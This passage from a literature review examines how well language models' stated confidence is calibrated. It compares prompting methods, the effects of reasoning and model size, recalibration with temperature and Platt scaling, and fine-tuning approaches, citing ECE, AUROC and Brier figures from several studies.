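Xiong and colleagues called the fresh-session method self-probing: the model answers in one chat and rates that answer in another, where it can't see how it reached the answer. Of the prompts they tested, self-probing improved most consistently on the plain request for GPT-4, while top-k worked best for GPT-3.5.

Asking for confidence in a follow-up question in the same conversation doesn't have the same benefit. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its guess and then, in a second turn, for the probability that the guess was correct. ECE was higher than when the model gave both at once, at 0.340 instead of 0.234 on science questions and 0.131 instead of 0.068 on trivia.

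The difference matches models' bias toward their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found this bias most pronounced in a group of wrong answers. Models correctly gave these answers near-zero confidence when they came from the user, but as much as 60% when they appeared as the model's own. A guess is still labelled as the model's in a second turn, but it need not be in a fresh session.

Judging an answer in isolation also has a drawback, because the model doesn't see competing answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) argues that merely reading a claim raises a model's confidence in it, especially when the model knows little about the subject. A model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% to 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990, although at most one can be right.

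### Candidates that add up to more than 100%

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this idea with 1,000 trivia questions. For each question, they took ten candidate answers from Qwen3-8B and had the model judge each one separately. In this test, they measured confidence as the token probability of "yes" against "no", not as a number the model wrote. The confidences for rival answers often added up to more than 1. The total was higher on average for questions the model got wrong, so a high total suggests a greater risk of error.

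Their correction divides the confidence in the chosen answer by the total for all the candidates:

corrected confidence = stated confidence / max(1, total confidence).

If a model gives 60% to 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985, the total is 150%, so the corrected confidence in 1980 is 60/150, or 40%. The "max" leaves the confidence unchanged when the total is below 100%, since the list may lack the right answer. A separate program reduces the weight of paraphrases, which would otherwise count twice.

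Their full method averages the corrected value with the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Its ECE was 0.077 lower than the best competing method's on trivia and 0.092 lower on SimpleQA. It also did better with ten model calls than measuring agreement did with 100.

*Hearsay or Fact?*, by Wang and Stengel-Eskin, also tested listing the candidates in one reply, and the confidences still often added up to more than 1, according to a literature review by Jhang (2026).

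Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, prompt the model to list all the possible answers and give them probabilities that add up to 1. For questions without fixed options, the model can assign part of the total to "None of the above". They compare this prompt with a plain request and a top-k prompt with two guesses. The table gives the ECE for each prompt.

| Model | Multiple choice: plain, two guesses, full distribution | Open questions: plain, two guesses, full distribution |
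|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.425, 0.393, 0.202 | 0.630, 0.570, 0.331 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.313, 0.302, 0.171 | 0.519, 0.477, 0.274 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263, 0.178, 0.136 | 0.277, 0.186, 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241, 0.195, 0.143 | 0.285, 0.242, 0.094 |

The full-distribution prompt gave the lowest ECE for every model and had little effect on accuracy. It also gave the highest AUROC, although the gain on multiple-choice questions was only 0.012 for Qwen3 4B, compared with 0.112 for GPT-4.1. The small model's stated confidence fell but became only slightly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

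Most of the improvement comes from the rule about the total. Without it, Qwen3 4B's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.202 to 0.391, about the same as with two guesses. Dividing by the total afterwards, instead of asking the model to do it, lowered the ECE further, to 0.145, but reduced AUROC from 0.670 to 0.645. On open questions, leaving out "None of the above" raised Qwen3 4B's ECE from 0.331 to 0.501, but GPT-4.1's only from 0.100 to 0.126. The extra option helped the small model more, probably because it is worse at listing the plausible answers.

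The distribution prompt fails when nobody can list the likely answers in advance. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3 4B had a higher ECE and a worse Brier score with the distribution prompt than with the plain prompt.

Jhang's own test, from October 2026, used a different format on 15 model configurations, including Qwen3-8B, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5.5 and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Each model estimated the probability of a statement before and after reading a sentence that made it more or less likely. It gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates. The share of estimates at the extreme ends of the scale was 7 to 39 percentage points lower with five estimates than with one, and it fell in all 15 configurations.

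The estimates also generally became less sensitive to the new sentence. The change in how far they moved ranged from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 13.7, compared with a usual movement of 16 to 29 points. Since the statements have no known true probability, the test can't show whether the less extreme estimates were better calibrated. It does show that a prompt can make a model look more cautious partly by making it respond less to evidence.

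### Newer small models

The results for Qwen3 4B seem to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that elaborate prompts harmed small models. The likely reason is that Yang and colleagues forbade any explanation in their elaborate prompts, while Wang and colleagues let the model reason about the candidates before it gave numbers. Qwen3 4B is also more recent than the three models in Yang's small-model group.

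*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) adds to the doubt about a fixed rule for which prompts work on small models. It tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that read both images and text, using questions about medical images. Only the top-k prompts consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence. Chain-of-thought helped little or not at all, and most other variants often made calibration worse. This is almost the reverse of Yang's ranking for models of the same size. Medical images are difficult for such models, so there is more overconfidence for a confidence-lowering prompt to remove.

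*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought prompting cut the ECE of Qwen2-VL-7B from 0.168 to 0.070 on one benchmark but worsened the ECE of MiniCPM-V-2.6, another small model. High confidence in wrong answers persisted with all six prompts the paper compared.

### Do larger models gain more or less?

Yang and colleagues conclude that large models benefit more from elaborate prompts. Xiong and colleagues found that better prompts help GPT-4 less than they help GPT-3.5. Both can be true. The explanation below is an inference from comparing their results, and no study has tested it.

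Yang compares models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to much larger ones, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Xiong compares only models within that larger group. A prompt can help only if the model can follow it and has an error that the prompt can remove. Yang's small and large models probably differ most in their ability to follow a complicated request. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can both follow one, but GPT-4 has less error left to remove.

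The comparison between models also depends on whether gains are measured in absolute or relative terms. On the mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-3.5's ECE by 56 points and GPT-4's by only about 25, but the relative reductions were similar, at 85% and 79%. Asking for four guesses on Tian's science questions lowered both models' ECE by 72%.

In Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, asking for two guesses lowered ECE by 8% in Qwen3 4B and 4% in Qwen3 30B, but by 32% in GPT-4.1 and 19% in DeepSeek-V3, much as Yang and colleagues would predict. The distribution prompt lowered ECE by 41% to 52% in all four models. Wang and colleagues write that smaller models gain more from it. This is true in absolute terms, because those models were more overconfident to begin with. Even with the distribution prompt, Qwen3 4B had an ECE of 0.202, higher than DeepSeek-V3's when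 asked for only two guesses.

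## Does reasoning before answering matter more than size?

Reasoning before answering can lower the confidence models state in wrong answers, which size alone rarely does. In several tests, a reasoning model was better calibrated than an ordinary model of the same size and similar accuracy. One model with 4 billion parameters that reasoned first was at least as well calibrated as GPT-4.1, which answered without reasoning first. Most of this gain comes from reasoning at all, rather than from reasoning longer. Longer reasoning helps when it leads to more right answers, but on factual questions it can raise confidence in wrong ones. Size still has a large effect on accuracy.

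Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering, often with false starts and checks. Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step improved calibration mainly by raising accuracy. Trained reasoning could work the same way, or it could make the model less confident when it is wrong. To distinguish these effects, a test has to compare models with similar accuracy or measure confidence on wrong answers alone.

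### One model with reasoning on and off

Qwen3 models can answer with or without long reasoning, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning within the same model. Tao and colleagues ran both modes on MMLU-Pro exam questions and found that reasoning consistently improved the confidence estimates. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model matched or beat much larger models such as GPT-4.1. In a comparison of representative models, reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%.

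Reasoning raised the AUROC of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's confidence percentages to about that of the 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning. The 0.6-billion-parameter model stayed near chance even with reasoning. Across all models in the study, those that reasoned had much lower ECE but only modestly higher AUROC.

Tao and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves these estimates even without higher accuracy. Their data only partly support this, because the figures exclude questions on which reasoning models ran out of space. The questions a model finishes are probably easier, so its accuracy on them may be higher, which by itself lowers ECE.

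### Reasoning models against ordinary models of the same size

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) controlled for accuracy more directly. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model stated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", each with a probability range. Two of the six question sets tested factual recall, where reasoning does little to help a model answer correctly.

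The table shows the results for one of these, NonambigQA, a set of questions from Google searches. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first and the reasoning model's second. For the Qwen2.5 family, the reasoning model is the version that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Family | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.814, 0.686 | 0.720, 0.749 |
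| GLM-4 | 64.0%, 57.0% | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.886, 0.779 | 0.643, 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 51.1%, 45.2% | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.813, 0.740 | 0.721, 0.743 |
| Qwen3 | 51.0%, 51.6% | 0.370, 0.246 | 0.880, 0.762 | 0.600, 0.710 |

The reasoning models were less accurate in three of the four families, but their ECE was lower in all four. Mean confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE, and this upper limit fell by 7 to 13 points. The improvement in ECE therefore came entirely from lower confidence. AUROC also rose, so the reasoning models did not lower their confidence by the same amount on every answer.

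The Qwen3 row comes from a version of the test that showed the phrases without probabilities. The paper's main tables give identical figures for Qwen3 with reasoning and another model, QwQ, on all six question sets, which looks like a copying error. Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Removing the six repeated results and correcting for one case of higher ECE that they seem to have missed makes it 26 of 30, which does not change the conclusion.

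On questions that need working out, more of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy. On the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, the reasoning version of EXAONE got 80.9% right, compared with 59.8% for the ordinary version, and ECE fell from 0.156 to 0.036. On graduate-level questions outside mathematics, both GLM models got 40.2% right. Reasoning still made the model less overconfident, lowering ECE from 0.460 to 0.327. But AUROC rose only from 0.516 to 0.572, so the reasoning model's confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

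In 2026, Michael and colleagues found a larger difference between five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models on LifeEval, the life-expectancy test where the highest possible average score is 56.8%. The two groups scored almost the same, 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models. The reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average and had an ECE of 0.037, while the chat models stated 66.5% and had an ECE of 0.150. The prompt told every model to work step by step, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the gap.

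DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are the closest match because they share a base model, and DeepSeek trained R1 to reason. ECE was 0.031 for R1 and 0.124 for V3. R1's confidence also followed question difficulty more closely, with a hard-easy coefficient of 0.053 compared with 0.782 for V3. In the Llama family, ECE on the same test was higher at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

### How much reasoning is enough

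Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the amount of reasoning in a single model, the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of Qwen2.5 as in the table above. They gave it 270 questions from five sets. TriviaQA, MMLU and SimpleQA mostly tested facts, while GSM8K and the 2024 AIME competition tested mathematics. The reasoning budget ranged from 0 to 3,500 tokens (short pieces of text). If the model stopped early, they added "Wait," to make it continue, and they cut off its reasoning when the budget ran out.

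The next table compares no reasoning with about 200 tokens of reasoning. The last column gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, a different signal that measures how much ten separately sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Questions | Accuracy: none, 200 tokens | AUROC of stated confidence: none, 200 tokens | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 39%, 55% | 0.56, 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Fact retrieval (126) | 51%, 53% | 0.66, 0.84 | 0.89 |
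| Mathematics (134) | 27%, 56% | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.86 |

Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed accuracy but greatly improved AUROC, while on mathematics accuracy doubled and AUROC rose less. Over all questions, accuracy reached 63% and AUROC 0.80 within 500 tokens, and the highest AUROC at any token budget was 0.88.

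Average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, while confidence in right answers stayed near 95%. Increasing size alone mostly fails to produce this effect. But a model that is 80% confident in its mistakes is still badly overconfident.

Podolak and Verma take the near-chance score without reasoning as a sign that the model has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty. They argue that it has to explore possible answers in its reasoning and then summarize what it found. As evidence, they showed that a second model could recover similar confidences from the reasoning text alone. Their claim that the model has no hidden estimate is overstated, because Cacioli's probe found a strong signal about errors inside a 4-billion-parameter model whose stated confidence was almost uninformative. Reasoning may bring out information that the model already has.

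Exploring alternatives seems to be the part of reasoning that improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning of the DeepSeek version of Qwen2.5, then asked the model for an answer and a confidence based on the edited text. On TriviaQA, the original reasoning gave an ECE of 0.042. Removing the model's explicit assessment of its confidence raised this only to 0.063, and removing hedges such as "maybe" raised it to 0.109. When GPT-4.1 cut the alternatives and changes of direction, leaving only the steps that led directly to the answer, ECE rose to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Accuracy stayed between 72% and 73% in all the edited versions.

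Ordinary models also benefited when Yoon and colleagues showed them three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.246 with the main prompt to 0.126 with the examples, although its accuracy was slightly lower. Examples in the prompt can therefore produce the effect without training.

Calibration did not necessarily improve further when Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue past the point where they would have stopped. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, by Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), reports the same experiments with the full-distribution prompt, which lowered ECE with little effect on accuracy, and also reports how much reasoning each prompt produced. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B wrote about 1,800 tokens when asked only for its confidence and 2,600 when asked to spread its probability over all the options. The extra text probably helped because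 the prompt gave the model something specific to consider.

### When longer reasoning raises confidence in errors

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more.

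They then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning level, where ECE equals the model's average stated confidence. From low to high reasoning, this average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. A model can't work out a fact it doesn't know, and the extra reasoning seems to have made these models more confident in the wrong answers they already had.

This looks like the opposite of what Podolak and Verma found on factual questions, but the two studies cover different ranges of reasoning length. Podolak and Verma saw most of the gain between no reasoning and a few hundred tokens, while Mei and colleagues started from models that were already reasoning. The studies also use different measures, and AUROC can improve even when confidence rises on all answers.

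Mei and colleagues found one kind of extra reasoning that lowered overconfidence in some models. They gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and told it to look for flaws before giving a new confidence estimate. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports the most striking figures against longer reasoning, though its task doesn't test verbalized confidence in the usual sense. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was given statements from climate reports and asked which of four confidence labels the scientists had attached to each one. As the reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the scientists' confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. On a similar test about causes of cancer, it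 rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

In both tests, the model guessed the experts' confidence rather than stating how likely its own answer was to be right. The results show that reasoning led Gemini to overestimate the strength of scientific evidence. Later papers cite these results as evidence that reasoning makes models more confident in their own mistakes, but the tests only weakly support that claim.

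*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports "highly similar trends" for instruction-tuned and reasoning models on three sets of short factual questions, including TriviaQA. The paper attributes this to such questions needing little multi-step reasoning. That can't be the whole reason, since Yoon and colleagues found clear gains on TriviaQA. However, they compared models from the same family, while *Calibration Is Not Enough* compares group averages, which can hide differences within families.

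### Varying size and reasoning together

Few studies vary both reasoning and model size. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked nine reasoning models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models also had to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The table shows the median error of the estimates at low and high reasoning effort, for a larger and a smaller model from each developer.

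| Developer | Larger model: low, high effort | Smaller model: low, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 23.6%, 22.9% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 89.9%, 91.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 70.6%, 37.3% | GPT-5 nano: 88.8%, 77.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 15.9%, 20.9% | Gemini 3 Flash: 24.1%, 24.4% |

The larger model was more accurate in every pair, while more reasoning effort clearly helped only OpenAI's models. Gemini 3 Pro seems to get worse with more effort, but at low effort it gave no valid answer to 21.5% of the questions, and the ones it did answer were probably easier.

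All the models were severely overconfident. Their ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. The figure was 42.6% for Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Haiku 4.5. Higher effort produced wider ranges, but the share that contained the true value did not change significantly.

On this test, size mattered more than the amount of reasoning. However, Hobor and colleagues did not test the same model with reasoning switched off, and turning reasoning on produced the largest gains in other studies. Their task also depends mostly on what a model remembers, which favours larger models. Part of Opus's advantage comes from accuracy rather than caution, because a range is more likely to contain the true value when its centre is close to that value. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) set out to compare two sizes of Llama at four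 reasoning budgets, but it tested the larger one only without reasoning and used just 47 trick questions.

Reasoning also seems to help larger models more. Yoon and colleagues repeated their comparison of reasoning and ordinary models at several sizes on NonambigQA, and the reasoning models' advantage in Brier score grew with model size. The smallest Qwen3 model, whose percentages did not improve with reasoning, fits this pattern. A model that small may not know enough to think of plausible alternatives to its first answer, and those alternatives seem to be why a reasoning model lowers its confidence.

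## Can a small model's stated confidence be repaired by recalibration or training?

A small model's stated confidence can be uninformative because the model has no information about which of its answers are wrong, or because it has that information but doesn't use it in the number it writes. In either case, recalibration, which adjusts stated confidences afterwards with a formula, can repair their average level but can't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training can improve that separation. Several models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters learned to state lower confidence on wrong answers, including some whose stated confidence had been no better than chance, and part of that gain carries over to new kinds of questions.

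### Two formulas for rescaling

Both standard formulas first convert a stated confidence c into log-odds:

logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c)).

A confidence of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95% has 2.94 and 5% has −2.94. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature T, and converts the result back into a probability:

new confidence = σ(logit(c) / T), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Researchers choose the temperature T that works best on questions with known answers. A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence toward 50%, so a stated 95% becomes 81% at T = 2 and 57% at T = 10.

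Platt scaling has two settings, a slope a and a shift b:

new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b).

With a = 1 and b = −4, a stated 95% becomes 26%.

The conversion to log-odds matters because the usual temperature formula is designed for raw scores, not probabilities. Some users apply it directly to the probabilities a model states for each of several options. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) showed that this squeezes the probabilities together. With two options and T = 1, every result falls between 27% and 73%. Taking logarithms first avoids the problem. On a task with six emotion labels, temperature scaling done this way cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Mixtral 8x7B from 0.169 to 0.049.

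### Why one temperature can't repair a very overconfident model

Shen proved that temperature scaling must fail for many small models. If a model always states more than 50%, all its log-odds are positive. Dividing them by any positive temperature leaves them positive, so every new confidence is still above 50%. If the model is right less than half the time, its average confidence must then exceed its accuracy, and ECE is at least as large as that gap:

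ECE > 0.5 − accuracy.

Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of the school science questions in ARC-Challenge correctly, and its raw expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.262. No temperature could lower it below 0.245, because temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%. Platt scaling lowered the ECE to 0.030 because its shift term, b, can move a confidence below 50%.

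In eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature reached the search limit of 100, which turns a stated confidence of 95% into 50.7%. Shen writes that the remaining error was within one percentage point of the predicted floor. In the published figures, this is true for five of the eight, and the other three are 1.5 to 3 points above the floor.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Raw ECE | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
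|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TruthfulQA | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.527 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.027 | 0.538 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of the 22 combinations, with one tie. Where temperature scaling did better, the difference was less than 0.02. Qwen2.5 14B on ARC was already so well calibrated that both formulas made its calibration slightly worse.

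### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the confidences, and so does Platt scaling when its slope is positive, which it was in all 22 combinations. AUROC therefore stays the same, so the table has only one column for it. After Platt scaling, Gemma 3 1B's average confidence on ARC is within 3 points of its accuracy. A user would learn that the model is wrong about three times in four, but not which answers are correct.

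A temperature fitted to one model and question set also doesn't carry over well to others. Across the 14 combinations of model and question set that a temperature could repair, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single shared temperature, 0.155 with a separate temperature for each question set, and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each model on each question set. Qwen2.5 7B needed a temperature of 0.97 on ARC, which is almost no change, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

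### Which models could answer alone

Shen then tested whether rescaled confidence is good enough to decide when a model should answer and when it should pass the question to a person. The model answers if its confidence reaches a threshold. Shen wanted to guarantee that at most 20% of these answers would be wrong.

For each possible threshold, Shen counted how many of 200 calibration questions the model would have answered and how many of those answers were wrong. The Clopper-Pearson limit, a standard statistical bound, then gives the highest error rate that is plausible given those counts. The guarantee was meant to hold with 95% confidence. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so Shen divided the permitted 5% chance of failure among them.

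Only three of the 22 combinations passed:

- Qwen2.5 14B on ARC could answer 99.8% of the test questions alone, with 8.1% of those answers wrong.
- Qwen2.5 7B on ARC could answer 93.3%, with 10.8% wrong.
- Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA could answer 43.6%, with 14.2% wrong.

Stated confidence contributed little to the two ARC results, because both models were accurate enough to answer nearly every question. It helped somewhat on TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5 14B got 21.5% of all questions wrong. The confidence threshold reduced this to 14.2% by withholding the model's answers to more than half of the questions.

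No combination passed at a 10% error rate, partly because 200 questions are too few. With 20 thresholds to try, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most 8 errors, so it must be right at least 96% of the time. Luck also affects which models pass at this sample size. Gemma 3 12B was right on 89.2% of the ARC test questions and failed at a 20% error rate, while Qwen2.5 7B passed with 87.9%.

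Shen tested five models using a confidence threshold chosen on ARC to keep the error rate within 20%. On TruthfulQA, all five exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a separate temperature for each question set reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but Llama 3.1 8B still exceeded the limit by about 30 points because its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

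### Whether there is a signal to recover

Training can improve that separation only if the model has some internal signal of whether its answers are correct. Cacioli's probe of Gemma 3 4B found a strong signal of this kind, even though the model's stated confidence was nearly useless. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other models also encode accurate information about their own correctness along one direction in their internal activity, while their stated confidence follows another direction almost at right angles to it.

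*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence with the predictions of a probe trained on the model's internal activity. The table gives Brier scores on trivia questions.

| Model | Stated confidence | Stated, with three examples in the prompt | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.116 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.103 |

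The probe's scores are nearly the same for all three models, so the two smaller ones seem to contain almost as much information about their errors as the largest. The three models differ in how much of that information their stated confidence reflects, and examples in the prompt did not help. Because the models come from three developers, this is weak evidence about the effect of size itself.

### Teaching GPT-3 its own success rates

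Lin and colleagues had shown in 2022 that a model can learn to state such information. They used 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. The training had four steps:

1. GPT-3 answered about 100 questions from each addition and subtraction sub-task.
2. The researchers computed its accuracy on each sub-task.
3. They attached that accuracy, as a percentage, to each of its answers in the sub-task, right or wrong.
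4. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting 10,000 or so examples to produce the percentage after the answer.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" kept GPT-3's original answers, so any change in the scores came from its confidence. A second version of the training had GPT-3 state its confidence with five labels instead of percentages. Meaningless names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better as labels than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest".

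The test used new kinds of problems. Some had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and others involved multiplication and division. Each cell gives the Brier score, then the ECE with equal-count bins.

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220, 0.164 | 0.155, 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374, 0.337 | 0.104, 0.094 |
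| Token probability of "True", after training | 0.337, 0.384 | 0.117, 0.071 |
| The same confidence every time | 0.341, 0.311 | 0.153, 0.085 |

The stated percentages were clearly best on problems with several right answers. GPT-3 was much more accurate on these than on its training problems, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21%, and the trained model raised its confidence, but not by enough. On multiplication and division, its percentages did no better than one fixed confidence, so the paper's conclusion that the training generalizes reasonably well to both sets is generous.

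Lin and colleagues also tried models with 6 and 7 billion parameters, but these solved so few problems that always stating 0% confidence would have been reasonably well calibrated. Later groups could train small models to state their confidence because newer small models answer far more questions correctly.

### Training on right and wrong answers

Accuracy on a sub-task is a crude label for confidence. For example, 10 × 10 gets a low confidence label because GPT-3 gets most products of two-digit numbers wrong. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B without confidence labels, using only a record of whether each answer was right.

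The model answers a question and begins to write its confidence. At that point, the program reads the probability q that the model gives to each possible number i from 0 to N, where N is 100 for the Llama model and 9 for the other two. The training loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/N)², summed over all the numbers,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the Brier score that the model would get on average if it drew its confidence from those probabilities. After a wrong answer, the loss is lowest when all the probability is on 0.

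Because the Brier score is proper, the model does best by stating the true chance. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty for stating c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c²,

which is smallest at c = p. A model that is right two times in three on questions of some kind should therefore write 67%.

The training questions came from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require several steps of reasoning. The table compares ECE on new HotpotQA questions with the average ECE on four other question sets: grade-school mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions, and questions that require unstated reasoning steps.

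| Model | HotpotQA: before, after | Four other sets: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480, 0.041 | 0.226, 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631, 0.421 | 0.315, 0.254 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677, 0.103 | 0.380, 0.210 |

About 2,000 training examples were enough for ConfTuner, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. Two methods from 2024, LACIE and SaySelf, need 10,000 and 90,000 examples respectively, with many sampled replies for each example, and they did worse on average in this comparison. LACIE cut the Llama model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 36.2% to 18.5%. ConfTuner usually lowered accuracy by a few points, and in some cases raised it.

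Li and colleagues also compared the trained Llama model's stated confidence with the probability the untrained model gave to the token "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. Averaged over the five sets, AUROC was 0.674 for the trained model's stated confidence, 0.669 for the token probability, and 0.592 for the untrained model's stated confidence. Training seems mostly to have taught the model to state information it already had. It also improved calibration, with an ECE of 0.108 for the trained model's stated confidence and 0.343 for the token probability.

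A model can also be trained to state confidence in another model's answers. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's replies, its ratings had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

### Counting right answers

Another way to make labels is to ask the model the same question several times. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) drew ten replies to each training question in the mathematics set GSM8K. The confidence label was the percentage of replies that matched the answer key. The researchers trained the model only on the stated confidence, not on the reasoning or the answer.

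At the size of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model's stated confidence is usually close to random. Training raised Qwen's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.496 to 0.677 and lowered its ECE from 0.193 to 0.055. For Llama 3.2 3B, AUROC rose from 0.506 to 0.813 and ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057. So even a model with 1.5 billion parameters can have information about whether its answers are correct that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

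When Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random as a control, the Llama model's ECE was still about half its untrained value and only about 0.05 higher than with the correct labels. Roughly two thirds of the improvement with correct labels therefore needed no information about individual questions.

The trained models also answered more accurately. They wrote longer replies, and the Llama model checked its own work in about 20% of its replies, compared with under 1.5% before. On MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems not used in training, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6% and its ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.178. Higher accuracy accounts for about half of that fall.

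### The Gemma 3 4B experiment

In 2026, Cacioli tried a similar method on Gemma 3 4B, registering the plan, including the conditions for giving up, before collecting results. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and its target confidence for each question depended on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

Under the plan, a question was kept only if the model's most frequent answer was right, so that training would not teach wrong answers. This filter removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including almost all those with a low confidence target. The remaining targets were nearly all 95%, and the model learned to say "95%". On 1,000 new trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the experiment ended under its registered rule.

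Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. This step was not in the plan, so it counts as exploratory.

| Signal, on the same 1,000 trivia questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.554 |
| Stated confidence, trained with the filter | 0.509 |
| Stated confidence, trained without the filter | 0.774 |
| Stated confidence, trained on shuffled targets | 0.501 |
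| Entropy of the first output token, untrained | 0.701 |

After training, the model's stated confidence outperformed the entropy of its output probabilities. The shuffled control shows that the gain depended on matching each target to its question, which is stronger evidence than a fall in expected calibration error. But accuracy dropped to 49.7%, so training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence.

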